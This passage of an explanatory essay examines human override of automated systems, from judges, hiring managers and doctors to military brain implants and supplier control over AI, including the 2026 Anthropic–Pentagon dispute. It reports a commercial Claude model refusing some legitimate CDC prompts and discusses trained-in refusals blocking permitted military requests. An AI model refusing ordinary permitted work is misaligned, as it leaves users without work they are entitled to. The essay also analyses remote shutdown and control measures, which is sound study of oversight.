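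Another difficulty was that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone with a low score. The misconduct rate among those defendants is close to the rate for the whole low-score group, so the researchers could use it to estimate how often the low-scoring defendants detained by other judges would have committed misconduct.

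On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The good judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. They had no more experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting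 trial, their release rate fell by roughly 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. A driver who has just heard about another crew's crash may overreact in the same way.

Restricting overrides to the skilled 10% would be difficult. The researchers could estimate the share of good judges but mostly couldn't identify them reliably, even with an average of about 610 cases each. A driver who overrides the steering five times a month would need ten years to reach 600 cases. A team that wants to know how good its drivers are will therefore have to test them in a simulator, where it can stage hundreds of faults and knows the right answer to each.

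The missing outcomes are a problem on the road too. If the driver blocks a swerve and nothing happens, the obstacle may have been a shadow or a small mine that the wheels missed. Engineers could let the disabled component keep recording what it would have done, with no connection to the steering, and inspect the spot later.

The study can't settle how well a driver would do. Most judges decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little direct evidence beyond what the algorithm had. A driver can see the road, and private information of this kind made the better judges better. But a driver has to decide in 1.5 seconds, while a judge has more time.

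Outside pressure changes how often people override recommendations more easily than it changes how well they do so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a wrong decision if they followed a recommendation.

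### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses data from 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

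The test seemed to work. Workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer, which matters in a job where the median worker leaves after 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often managers made exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

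In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these managers were giving up length of service for better work. Applicants whom a manager passed over for someone with a red score, then hired in a later month, stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. When managers chose yellow applicants over green, the difference was only 4% and could have been chance.

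The firms didn't record job offers, so some "exceptions" may have been cases where every green applicant had said no. The study also wasn't an experiment, since nobody assigned managers to override more or less. The workers did their jobs alone, and the managers generally didn't supervise them after hiring. The managers might therefore never have learned whether an override was a good idea, whereas a driver who takes the wheel learns this within seconds.

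### Doctors and computer warnings

Hospitals have the longest record of people overriding machines. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 of these alerts over three years in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors overrode about 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

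The rate varied widely around this average by type of alert. About 92% of doctors' overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with only 12% of their overrides of kidney function alerts from the same program. If the hospital gave doctors a single switch for all alerts, they would have to choose between putting up with the useless ones and losing the kidney warnings. The patrol vehicle's driver is better off with separate switches for steering and warnings for the same reason.

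A prescription alert is only advice. The doctor who dismisses it has usually met the patient, and no machine is moving while they decide. The study is therefore better evidence about how people respond to frequent warnings than about how they take over a machine.

In experiments with newer AI, people have been too ready to agree with it. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with ChatGPT suggestions they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. The course evidently hadn't taught them to catch every error, but the sample was small and the doctors had no patients to examine.

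In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), about 2,800 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors. Nobody was in danger, but the work was dull, as is watching a reliable steering system for three hours. If drivers must do ten minutes of paperwork each time they press their switch, the unit can expect them to press it less often, including when they need to.

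Judges and hiring managers overrode the machine too often, while the doctors given faulty suggestions overrode it too rarely. The difference may come from what each person already believed. A judge with a strong impression of a defendant, which is often wrong, can weigh it against the score, while an unsure doctor has only the suggestion to rely on. Neither group was good at telling when the machine was right and when it was mistaken.

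### Giving people a little control

People may refuse to use the machine at all if the switch is taken away from everyone except those who have shown they can use it well.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could rely on their own guesses or on a statistical model that they were told was imperfect. Many rejected the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. They were considerably more likely to choose it if they could adjust the forecasts, and they performed better as a result. Being allowed to move a forecast by two percentile points was almost as attractive as being allowed to move it by ten.

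It may therefore be worth giving a person a limited right to override the AI, even if their judgment is mediocre. Their adjustments might make the AI perform slightly worse, but they would otherwise have switched it off and done even worse without it. In the patrol vehicle, for example, the driver could shift the AI's path by up to half a metre either way, or set how cautiously it passes parked cars.

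Unlike a car or an aircraft, a forecast can't crash while someone is adjusting it. The Auto GCAS testers found that a small push in the last seconds could be the most dangerous input. The two findings are compatible if the driver may adjust the steering freely while there is time, but in the final second before a collision must either leave the AI alone or take over completely. Engineers would have to find out on a test track when that final second begins, as the Air Force did with its pilots.

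### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include hiring tests like the one Hoffman and colleagues studied. Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, notice faults and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A switch that cut power to a moving machine and left it coasting wouldn't meet this standard.

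Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

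The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover an army's patrol vehicle. These two articles also mostly don't apply to civilian cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates them under separate laws. However, lawmakers have to take Article 14 into account when they add AI rules to those laws.

Even where the articles apply, they don't give the person who works with the machine control of the switch. The deployer chooses who oversees the machine and could choose a shift supervisor in another room, but whoever it chooses must be able to stop the machine in practice. If the machine can injure someone within two seconds and the supervisor needs five to hear about the problem, the deployer would have to assign the job to somebody standing next to the machine.

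## When the AI is worn by or implanted in a team member

Sometimes a team member wears the AI component or has it implanted. Switching it off can then bring back a tremor or change the person's mood. A wrongful stop may injure that person even if the vehicle stays safely on the road.

### How a closed-loop device works

A closed-loop neural device measures brain activity and uses the result to decide how to stimulate the brain. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull record electrical signals. An algorithm searches these for a pattern it has learned, such as the activity that comes before a seizure. If it finds one, the device sends a small current into the brain, measures again and adjusts the current. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski compares the device to a fitness tracker and pacemaker combined, and points out that it works without the user's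 full awareness.

Other devices turn the signals into commands for a machine, such as a drone. A device can also do both. Gielas, a researcher who writes about military neurotechnology, gives the example of a prosthetic arm that moves when the wearer thinks of a movement and stimulates the brain so that the wearer can feel how hard it grips.

Suppose the patrol vehicle's driver wears a headset that stimulates the brain when it detects drowsiness, and starts braking when it detects that the driver is about to brake. This device is invented, but it shows how many places a switch could go:

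| What the switch stops | What carries on | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the brakes | Measurement and stimulation | Driver, commander, support centre |
| Automatic adjustment | Stimulation at a fixed level | Driver, doctor, maker |
| All stimulation | Measurement, and perhaps braking | Driver, doctor, anyone with remote access |
| Power to the whole device | Nothing | Driver, or anyone who can pull the headset off |

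The commander could disconnect the headset from the brakes without changing anything in the driver's head. The other switches all affect the driver's brain.

Unlike switching off an implant, removing it takes surgery. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* reports that tissue had grown over the experimental electrode arrays that surgeons removed. In one participant, the surgeon judged it unsafe to keep cutting to retrieve the full length of the wires.

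### What exists and what is proposed

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a steady current. Newer "adaptive" systems adjust the current to the patient's brain activity. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients tried both kinds for two weeks each. As a group they reported better overall well-being on the adaptive kind, and six chose to keep it. They knew which kind they were using, so their expectations may have influenced the result. The researchers also had to deal with electrical interference that made the system adapt wrongly. A patient whose system does this can go back to steady stimulation, which is simple and familiar.

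Some people with epilepsy have implants that respond to abnormal brain activity. One patient in *Responsive Neurostimulation of the Anterior Thalamic Nuclei in Refractory Genetic Generalized Epilepsy* had seizures almost daily before the operation and had gone nine months without one by the end of the study. A more ambitious design exists only as a proposal. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* describes a hypothetical veteran who drinks a beer and gets a text from his implant saying his seizure risk is 64%. He can ignore its advice not to have another, but the implant also starts stimulating his brain without his approval.

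Military devices are less advanced. According to Kamienski, the US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention, and another firm is developing a helmet that monitors helicopter pilots. These devices measure the brain but don't stimulate it. Kamienski expects stimulation to be the next stage. A healthy person has steered several drones by thought alone, but Gielas, in *Wounds and Vulnerabilities*, described the technology in 2024 as still at the clinical stage, with major scientific and engineering problems to solve. Most claims about soldiers who wear such devices are therefore forecasts, and the best evidence comes from patients.

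### Patients who control their own stimulation

Spinal cord stimulators, which treat chronic pain, have long come with a controller for the patient. According to *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations*, written from a manufacturer's perspective, patients could adjust the stimulation within limits set by their physician. The first implants also had a magnet-operated switch. Makers had borrowed it from pacemakers, where it let emergency staff quickly turn off a device that was out of control. They later dropped it because everyday magnets could turn a stimulator off by accident. After that, only the patient's and the clinician's controllers could turn the stimulator off, so a stranger with a magnet could no longer help.

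The physician's limits can be too tight. In *Remote Programming in Patients With Parkinson's Disease After Deep Brain Stimulation*, five of 27 patients had poorly controlled symptoms because they couldn't raise the voltage far enough with their controllers. Doctors fixed this over a remote link in 15 minutes. They widened the permitted range for 15 of the 27 patients.

Wider limits carry a different risk, because stimulation can affect the judgement of the person holding the controller. Seven of the 18 patients interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* had about two days of unusually high energy and spirits after a change of settings, usually a voltage increase. Most enjoyed it and wished it would last longer. A programmer quoted in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* has learned to raise the current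 very gradually so that patients don't "chase" the good feeling.

*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reviews studies in which some Parkinson's patients gambled or drove dangerously during more severe episodes of mania. Doctors could often relieve the mania by reducing the stimulation or moving it to a different part of the electrode. Two of the ten patients in *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder* became euphoric and talked excessively. They were in hospital, so the staff noticed and turned the stimulation down or off within hours, and the symptoms disappeared at once. At home, the same patients might have felt too well to use the controller themselves.

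The earlier swerve example treated the driver's error rate as independent of the component. With a brain stimulator, the fault that makes a stop necessary may also leave the wearer feeling that nothing is wrong. A patient could guard against this by agreeing, while well, that a partner or doctor may lower the stimulation if particular signs appear.

Patients can also be wrong about whether a device is helping. One woman in the epilepsy study believed her seizures had improved, but the recordings from her brain didn't support this.

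Restarting a device can also cause problems. In *Case Report*, a man with a brain stimulator had episodes of stuttering, involuntary swearing and jerking movements. After doctors restarted the device at its original settings, the episodes returned about six times a day, and he remembered little of them. He was under observation in hospital, which is a good setting for testing a restart. Devices can also shut off without anyone choosing it. In one study summarised in *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder*, the battery ran down in four of six patients.

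### The patient who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had the opposite problem. In 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne gave her an experimental implant made by NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit showed a red light when a seizure was likely. The device didn't stimulate her brain, so she prevented the seizure herself by taking a drug in time.

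The Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* quotes at length from a case report by Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook about a woman with a computer implanted in her brain. She had an average of three seizures a month before the operation and none during the two-year trial. During the trial she also began to drive and felt that she made better decisions.

Then NeuroVista ran out of money. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and the company could no longer support it. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to have hers removed. Her seizures came back, and she told the researchers that she had gone into mourning: "It was a part of me."

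According to the case report, the company had "dismissed the objections and resistance" of the patient. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine feature based partly on an interview with Leggett, gives a milder account, in which she was grateful that everyone involved was sympathetic and had let her keep the implant as long as possible. Both accounts may be accurate, since even sympathetic staff may have had no safe way to leave it in. If a lead had broken or the wound had become infected, she would have had no company to turn to.

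Ienca argues that once an implant has become part of a person, nobody should remove it without their consent except out of medical necessity, and compares doing so to taking an organ. The case report appeals to the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter doesn't govern an American company's trial in Australia, so in Leggett's case the argument is more moral than legal. A right to keep the implant would also have been of little use to her unless someone was obliged to replace the battery. Other suppliers also withdraw services that people depend on, but withdrawing support for an implant is more likely to leave the customer needing surgery.

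Another participant in the same trial, Hannah Galvin, hated her device. It flashed constantly because it was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed, felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her complaints seriously, and was very relieved when the device was removed. Engineers judging it only by its accuracy would have had no reason to switch it off. But whether an implant improves someone's life depends partly on what it is like to live with, and the wearer knows most about that.

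### Whether a soldier can refuse

Leggett and Galvin were volunteers. A soldier may also volunteer, but has superiors who decide on promotions and postings. In the United States, a Defense Department instruction and a federal regulation known as the Common Rule protect soldiers who take part in research. Gielas argues that complying with these rules isn't enough to ensure informed consent. Badly wounded special forces soldiers may see a trial as their last hope of getting their abilities back, and so play down its risks. They also tend to put the mission first and hide their injuries to stay with their unit.

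As a partial remedy, Gielas cites a proposal by Eran Klein and Jeffrey Ojemann to spread the explanation over several sessions and have volunteers imagine in detail living with the device. Gielas also wants the military to settle before any trial who will pay for a volunteer's later care, update the software and deal with malfunctions, which seems the least it should do after Leggett's experience.

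Research rules don't settle whether an officer may order a soldier to wear a finished device on duty. Armies already order soldiers to wear helmets and accept vaccinations, so a commander could argue that headphones that detect drowsiness are just more equipment, although they also collect private information about the soldier's mind. Ordering stimulation is harder to defend because it changes how the soldier feels and thinks. Ordering an implant would be harder still, because it requires brain surgery that may not be fully reversible.

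States could avoid part of the problem by banning the riskiest devices. Gielas discusses a treaty that would prohibit either invasive military interfaces or the direct control of weapons through any interface. It would be modeled on the 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind soldiers but did not ban other lasers. A ban on implants would not settle whether a soldier can refuse a headset.

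A soldier also needs to be able to withdraw consent. Kamienski observes that someone can agree to use a device without being able to understand how it influences them from moment to moment. A driver who accepted the headset at the base may discover on patrol that it makes them reckless. If switching it off means losing their place in the crew, they may leave it on anyway.

### The commander's case and the wearer's

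The commander has good reasons to want some control. Militaries are attracted to these devices mainly for their speed. If the headset starts braking half a second before the driver's foot would, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second begins to slow 7.5 metres earlier, so the commander needs to know if the driver switches the headset off, as with the automatic steering. The commander may also notice that the driver has become dangerously elated when the driver can't tell. And if someone hacks the headsets, the unit may have to shut them all down at once. Researchers have shown that hijacking a brain device is feasible, though in 2024 Gielas knew of no real incident.

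The wearer can argue that their body isn't the unit's equipment. If the commander switches off the stimulation, the driver suffers any relapse or sudden exhaustion. The commander can't feel these effects and usually has no medical training to judge them. The commander may also have a motive to leave the stimulation on, because an alert driver can keep going for another six hours. A remote switch would also give a hacker another way into the system.

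The wearer's argument is especially strong for devices that affect mood. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought that patients see a tremor as a dysfunction but see their mood and energy as part of who they are.

The commander can meet most needs without intervening in the driver's body, by disconnecting the headset from the brakes, ordering a lower speed or giving the wheel to someone else. Gielas similarly suggests that devices that only monitor the brain could identify an overloaded soldier so that a less stressed one takes over the decisions. These measures respect the commander's general authority without letting the commander adjust anyone's brain.

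The hardest case is a device that makes an armed soldier manic. Taking away the soldier's weapon may not be enough, and the soldier may refuse to turn the stimulation down. Letting someone else trigger an emergency stop seems justified here, but the stop should only return the device to a setting that the soldier and a doctor chose and tested beforehand, because off could be the most dangerous setting for some implants, such as one that prevents seizures.

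### Who answers for what the device does

In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) examines two hypothetical designs for a remotely controlled vehicle with a machine gun. In the first, the soldier fires by consciously imagining pressing a button. In the second, the soldier looks at a rapid series of images, and the gun fires when the soldier's brain reacts to a target, before the soldier is aware of seeing it.

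A soldier using the second design can switch the device off at any time but can't veto a particular shot. The images appear 200 to 500 milliseconds apart, so if the soldier takes 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and switch off, three to seven more images will have appeared. Mistakes are also likely. Koecke cites a 2017 experiment in which participants had to engage people carrying a gun and spare people without one, and the median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

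Koecke concludes that the first design is lawful but the second is not, because the soldier can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or keep harm to civilians in proportion. Some scholars would accept a system if tests showed that its results were lawful. For the second design, soldiers could review their subconscious choices afterwards to check whether they agreed with them. But Koecke sides with the majority, who want a person to supervise each decision and be able to intervene.

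Koecke argues that the soldier is still a person using a weapon and has not become a weapon, partly because the soldier can end the connection at any time. A lockout that let only the commander end it would weaken this argument considerably.

After a wrongful killing, investigators would have to work out whether the soldier intended it, the device malfunctioned or the algorithm misread the soldier's brain. Gielas suggests that recordings of stress and mental load could help show whether an act was deliberate. But the recordings would also expose the soldier's private mental states, and a device that misread the soldier's intention may have misread their stress too.

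Patients worry about responsibility too. Some of the 15 people with brain stimulators in a study described in *Using brain-computer interfaces* were wary of a closed-loop version, partly because others might hold the device responsible for what the patients did or said. The patients could then lose the credit for their good decisions as well as avoid the blame for their bad ones.

Under the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority or ability, a soldier who couldn't veto a shot shouldn't answer for it as if they had chosen it. They may still have to answer for switching the device on when they knew it made mistakes. The officers who approved it or ordered its use would share the responsibility.

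The same reasoning applies to stimulation that changes behaviour. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and his own family two days after his operation. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation. If a soldier in that state attacked a colleague, and only the commander could turn the stimulation down, the commander would be accountable for leaving it on.

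## Control by suppliers, remote centres and other outside parties

Rita Leggett lost her implant because a company in Seattle could no longer support it. The patrol vehicle's crew also depend on a company, which may be able to disable their AI steering remotely, from another continent. That depends mostly on where the software runs and whether the vehicle has a connection.

### Four ways to stop a component from outside

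The quickest way for an outside party to switch off the AI is by remote command. For example, a support centre can send a signal that switches off a patrol vehicle's AI steering. This works only if the maker has built a receiver for the signal into the vehicle and the data link is working.

The maker can also withdraw a hosted service, in which the AI runs on the maker's computers. The vehicle sends them camera images and gets steering instructions back, so the maker can stop the AI just by no longer replying. Losing the connection has the same effect. Software on the customer's own machines depends less on the supplier, but it can still stop working if it has to renew its licence with them. If the patrol vehicle's licence lasted 30 days, a crew cut off for 31 days would lose the steering even though nobody had decided to stop it.

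An update can replace the software with a version that does less, for example one that no longer steers at night. Updates usually arrive over the link, but a mechanic can install one on a disconnected vehicle from a memory stick. The army can test each version and reject the ones it doesn't want, as long as the vehicle doesn't install updates automatically.

Finally, before delivery, the maker can train the AI to refuse certain tasks. The refusal is part of the model, so it still works when a tunnel or jamming cuts the connection, but the maker can't lift it by phone if the crew turn out to need the forbidden manoeuvre. A learned refusal is also less exact than a written rule. For example, an AI trained not to drive at people might refuse to pass a field of scarecrows.

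| Method | Does it work on a disconnected vehicle? | When the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote command | No | During the patrol |
| Withdrawal of a hosted service | The service has already stopped | At any time |
| Update | Only if someone installs it by hand | Before the new version goes out |
| Trained-in refusal | Yes | Before delivery |

A maker can also forbid a use in the contract, but the contract can't physically prevent it. If the army breaks this term and the maker finds out, the maker can complain, sue or decline to renew.

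### The dispute over Claude

In 2026, two US courts had to consider how much power a supplier keeps over military AI. The supplier was Anthropic, and its customer was the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the department's version of Claude allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't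 yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the department objected to a company setting limits on the military beyond those in the law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

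Two events had added to this fear of a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer can't easily wait for a company to answer during an attack. Later, an Anthropic executive asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the department didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it.

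Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

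Anthropic replied, in evidence that the government didn't rebut, that once its models were on the department's systems, it could not access, alter or shut them down, or see what users typed. The models don't change by themselves. To change one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. It therefore had no remote shutdown command and no hosted service to withdraw. It needed the department's cooperation to update a model, though it could still train refusals into the next one.

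The department changed its argument accordingly. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The department later told the court that real-time access to deployed models was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own policy judgements into a future version.

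### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the first designation on 27 August. The statute behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had not properly considered milder measures. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

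Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief for the government in the other case.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the second designation by two votes to one. The statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

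The outcome depended heavily on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant something sinister, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed beside it. The majority read the word as "arrange, operate, or control", according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by training it to refuse some tasks, regardless of motive, though the majority accepted that its intentions were noble. The court also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not in retaliation for its views.

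The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

Suppose the patrol vehicle's maker openly limits its speed to 90 kilometres an hour. This isn't a supply chain risk under Lin's reading of her statute, but under the majority's reading of the other statute it could count as manipulation, as could almost any safety feature. The secretary would still have to determine that excluding the maker was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do. How much this requirement protects suppliers depends on how closely courts check the secretary's reasons.

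Neither ruling found that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. In summarising its reasons, the D.C. Circuit relied on the trained-in restrictions, on occasions when they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and on the department's uncertainty after the dispute over the overseas operation. In the California case, the government had cited one such occasion, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

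Unexpected refusals are a problem for a military user, and testing can't rule them out. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing the fault, but an army that makes a million requests will meet it about 100 times. But other companies' models can refuse too. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users can't inspect. Replacing Claude would therefore remove the two contractual prohibitions but not the risk of a refusal.

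Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. That day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). The military had used Claude in the Iran war earlier in the year, even after the contract talks collapsed.

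### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI said the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement ruled out using them to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would provide the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and would run its own safety checks, with security-cleared staff involved.

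This could make OpenAI better able to stop a use than Anthropic was, because a company that checks live requests can block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the department's requests at all. It is less clear how far OpenAI could go without breaching its contract, since the company has published only parts of the text. Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

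The cloud-only rule keeps the model in a data centre and off the weapon, so a drone that has lost its link can't use the model to choose what to attack, without anyone having to enforce this. But an officer with a good connection could still use the model to choose a target, then send the coordinates to a drone that flies there by itself.

A cloud-only component would be a poor choice for steering the patrol vehicle, because at 15 metres a second it travels 30 metres during a two-second dropout. A hosted service would suit route planning better, since the crew can drive for several minutes on the last plan they received.

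### The reported Starlink shut-off

Suppliers of other technology have faced similar accusations. Since 2022, Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink isn't an AI component, but drones and artillery units that depend on it stop working properly when they lose the connection.

Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. It said that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, including some around Kherson, that surveillance drones lost their connection, and that artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official said that an attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk had said a few months before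 the report that he would never switch off Ukraine's terminals.

Outsiders can't establish what happened, because the report relies on anonymous sources and SpaceX flatly denies it. If the report is right, a private person in California made a decision that affected a battle, and the soldiers who lost their connection had no way to appeal. If SpaceX is right, a fault or Russian jamming may have cut the connection. The soldiers would have seen the same dead screen either way. Armies that rely on a hosted service therefore need a record of why it stopped, kept where the supplier can't change it.

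In a separate incident near Crimea, also in 2022, Musk refused a request to activate coverage. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned it off as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, but later corrected this because the coverage had never been on. The drones were equally useless without it, but a crew can plan around a refusal if they know about it, because the supplier hasn't taken away something they were already depending on.

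### The range safety officer

A range safety officer has long had the power to destroy a rocket that threatens people on the ground. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, this officer works for the US Space Force, not for the company whose rocket is flying.

Before the launch, engineers draw limits on a map. During the flight, a computer keeps calculating where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If this point is about to cross a limit, the officer sends a radio command that shuts down the engines or sets off charges to break up the rocket. The limits leave room for delay, because a rocket travelling at two kilometres a second covers six kilometres during a three-second reaction.

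The range safety officer's duty is to protect the public, even if that endangers the crew. The space shuttle carried destruct charges even though astronauts were on board. When Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters flew on out of control, and the range safety officer destroyed them.

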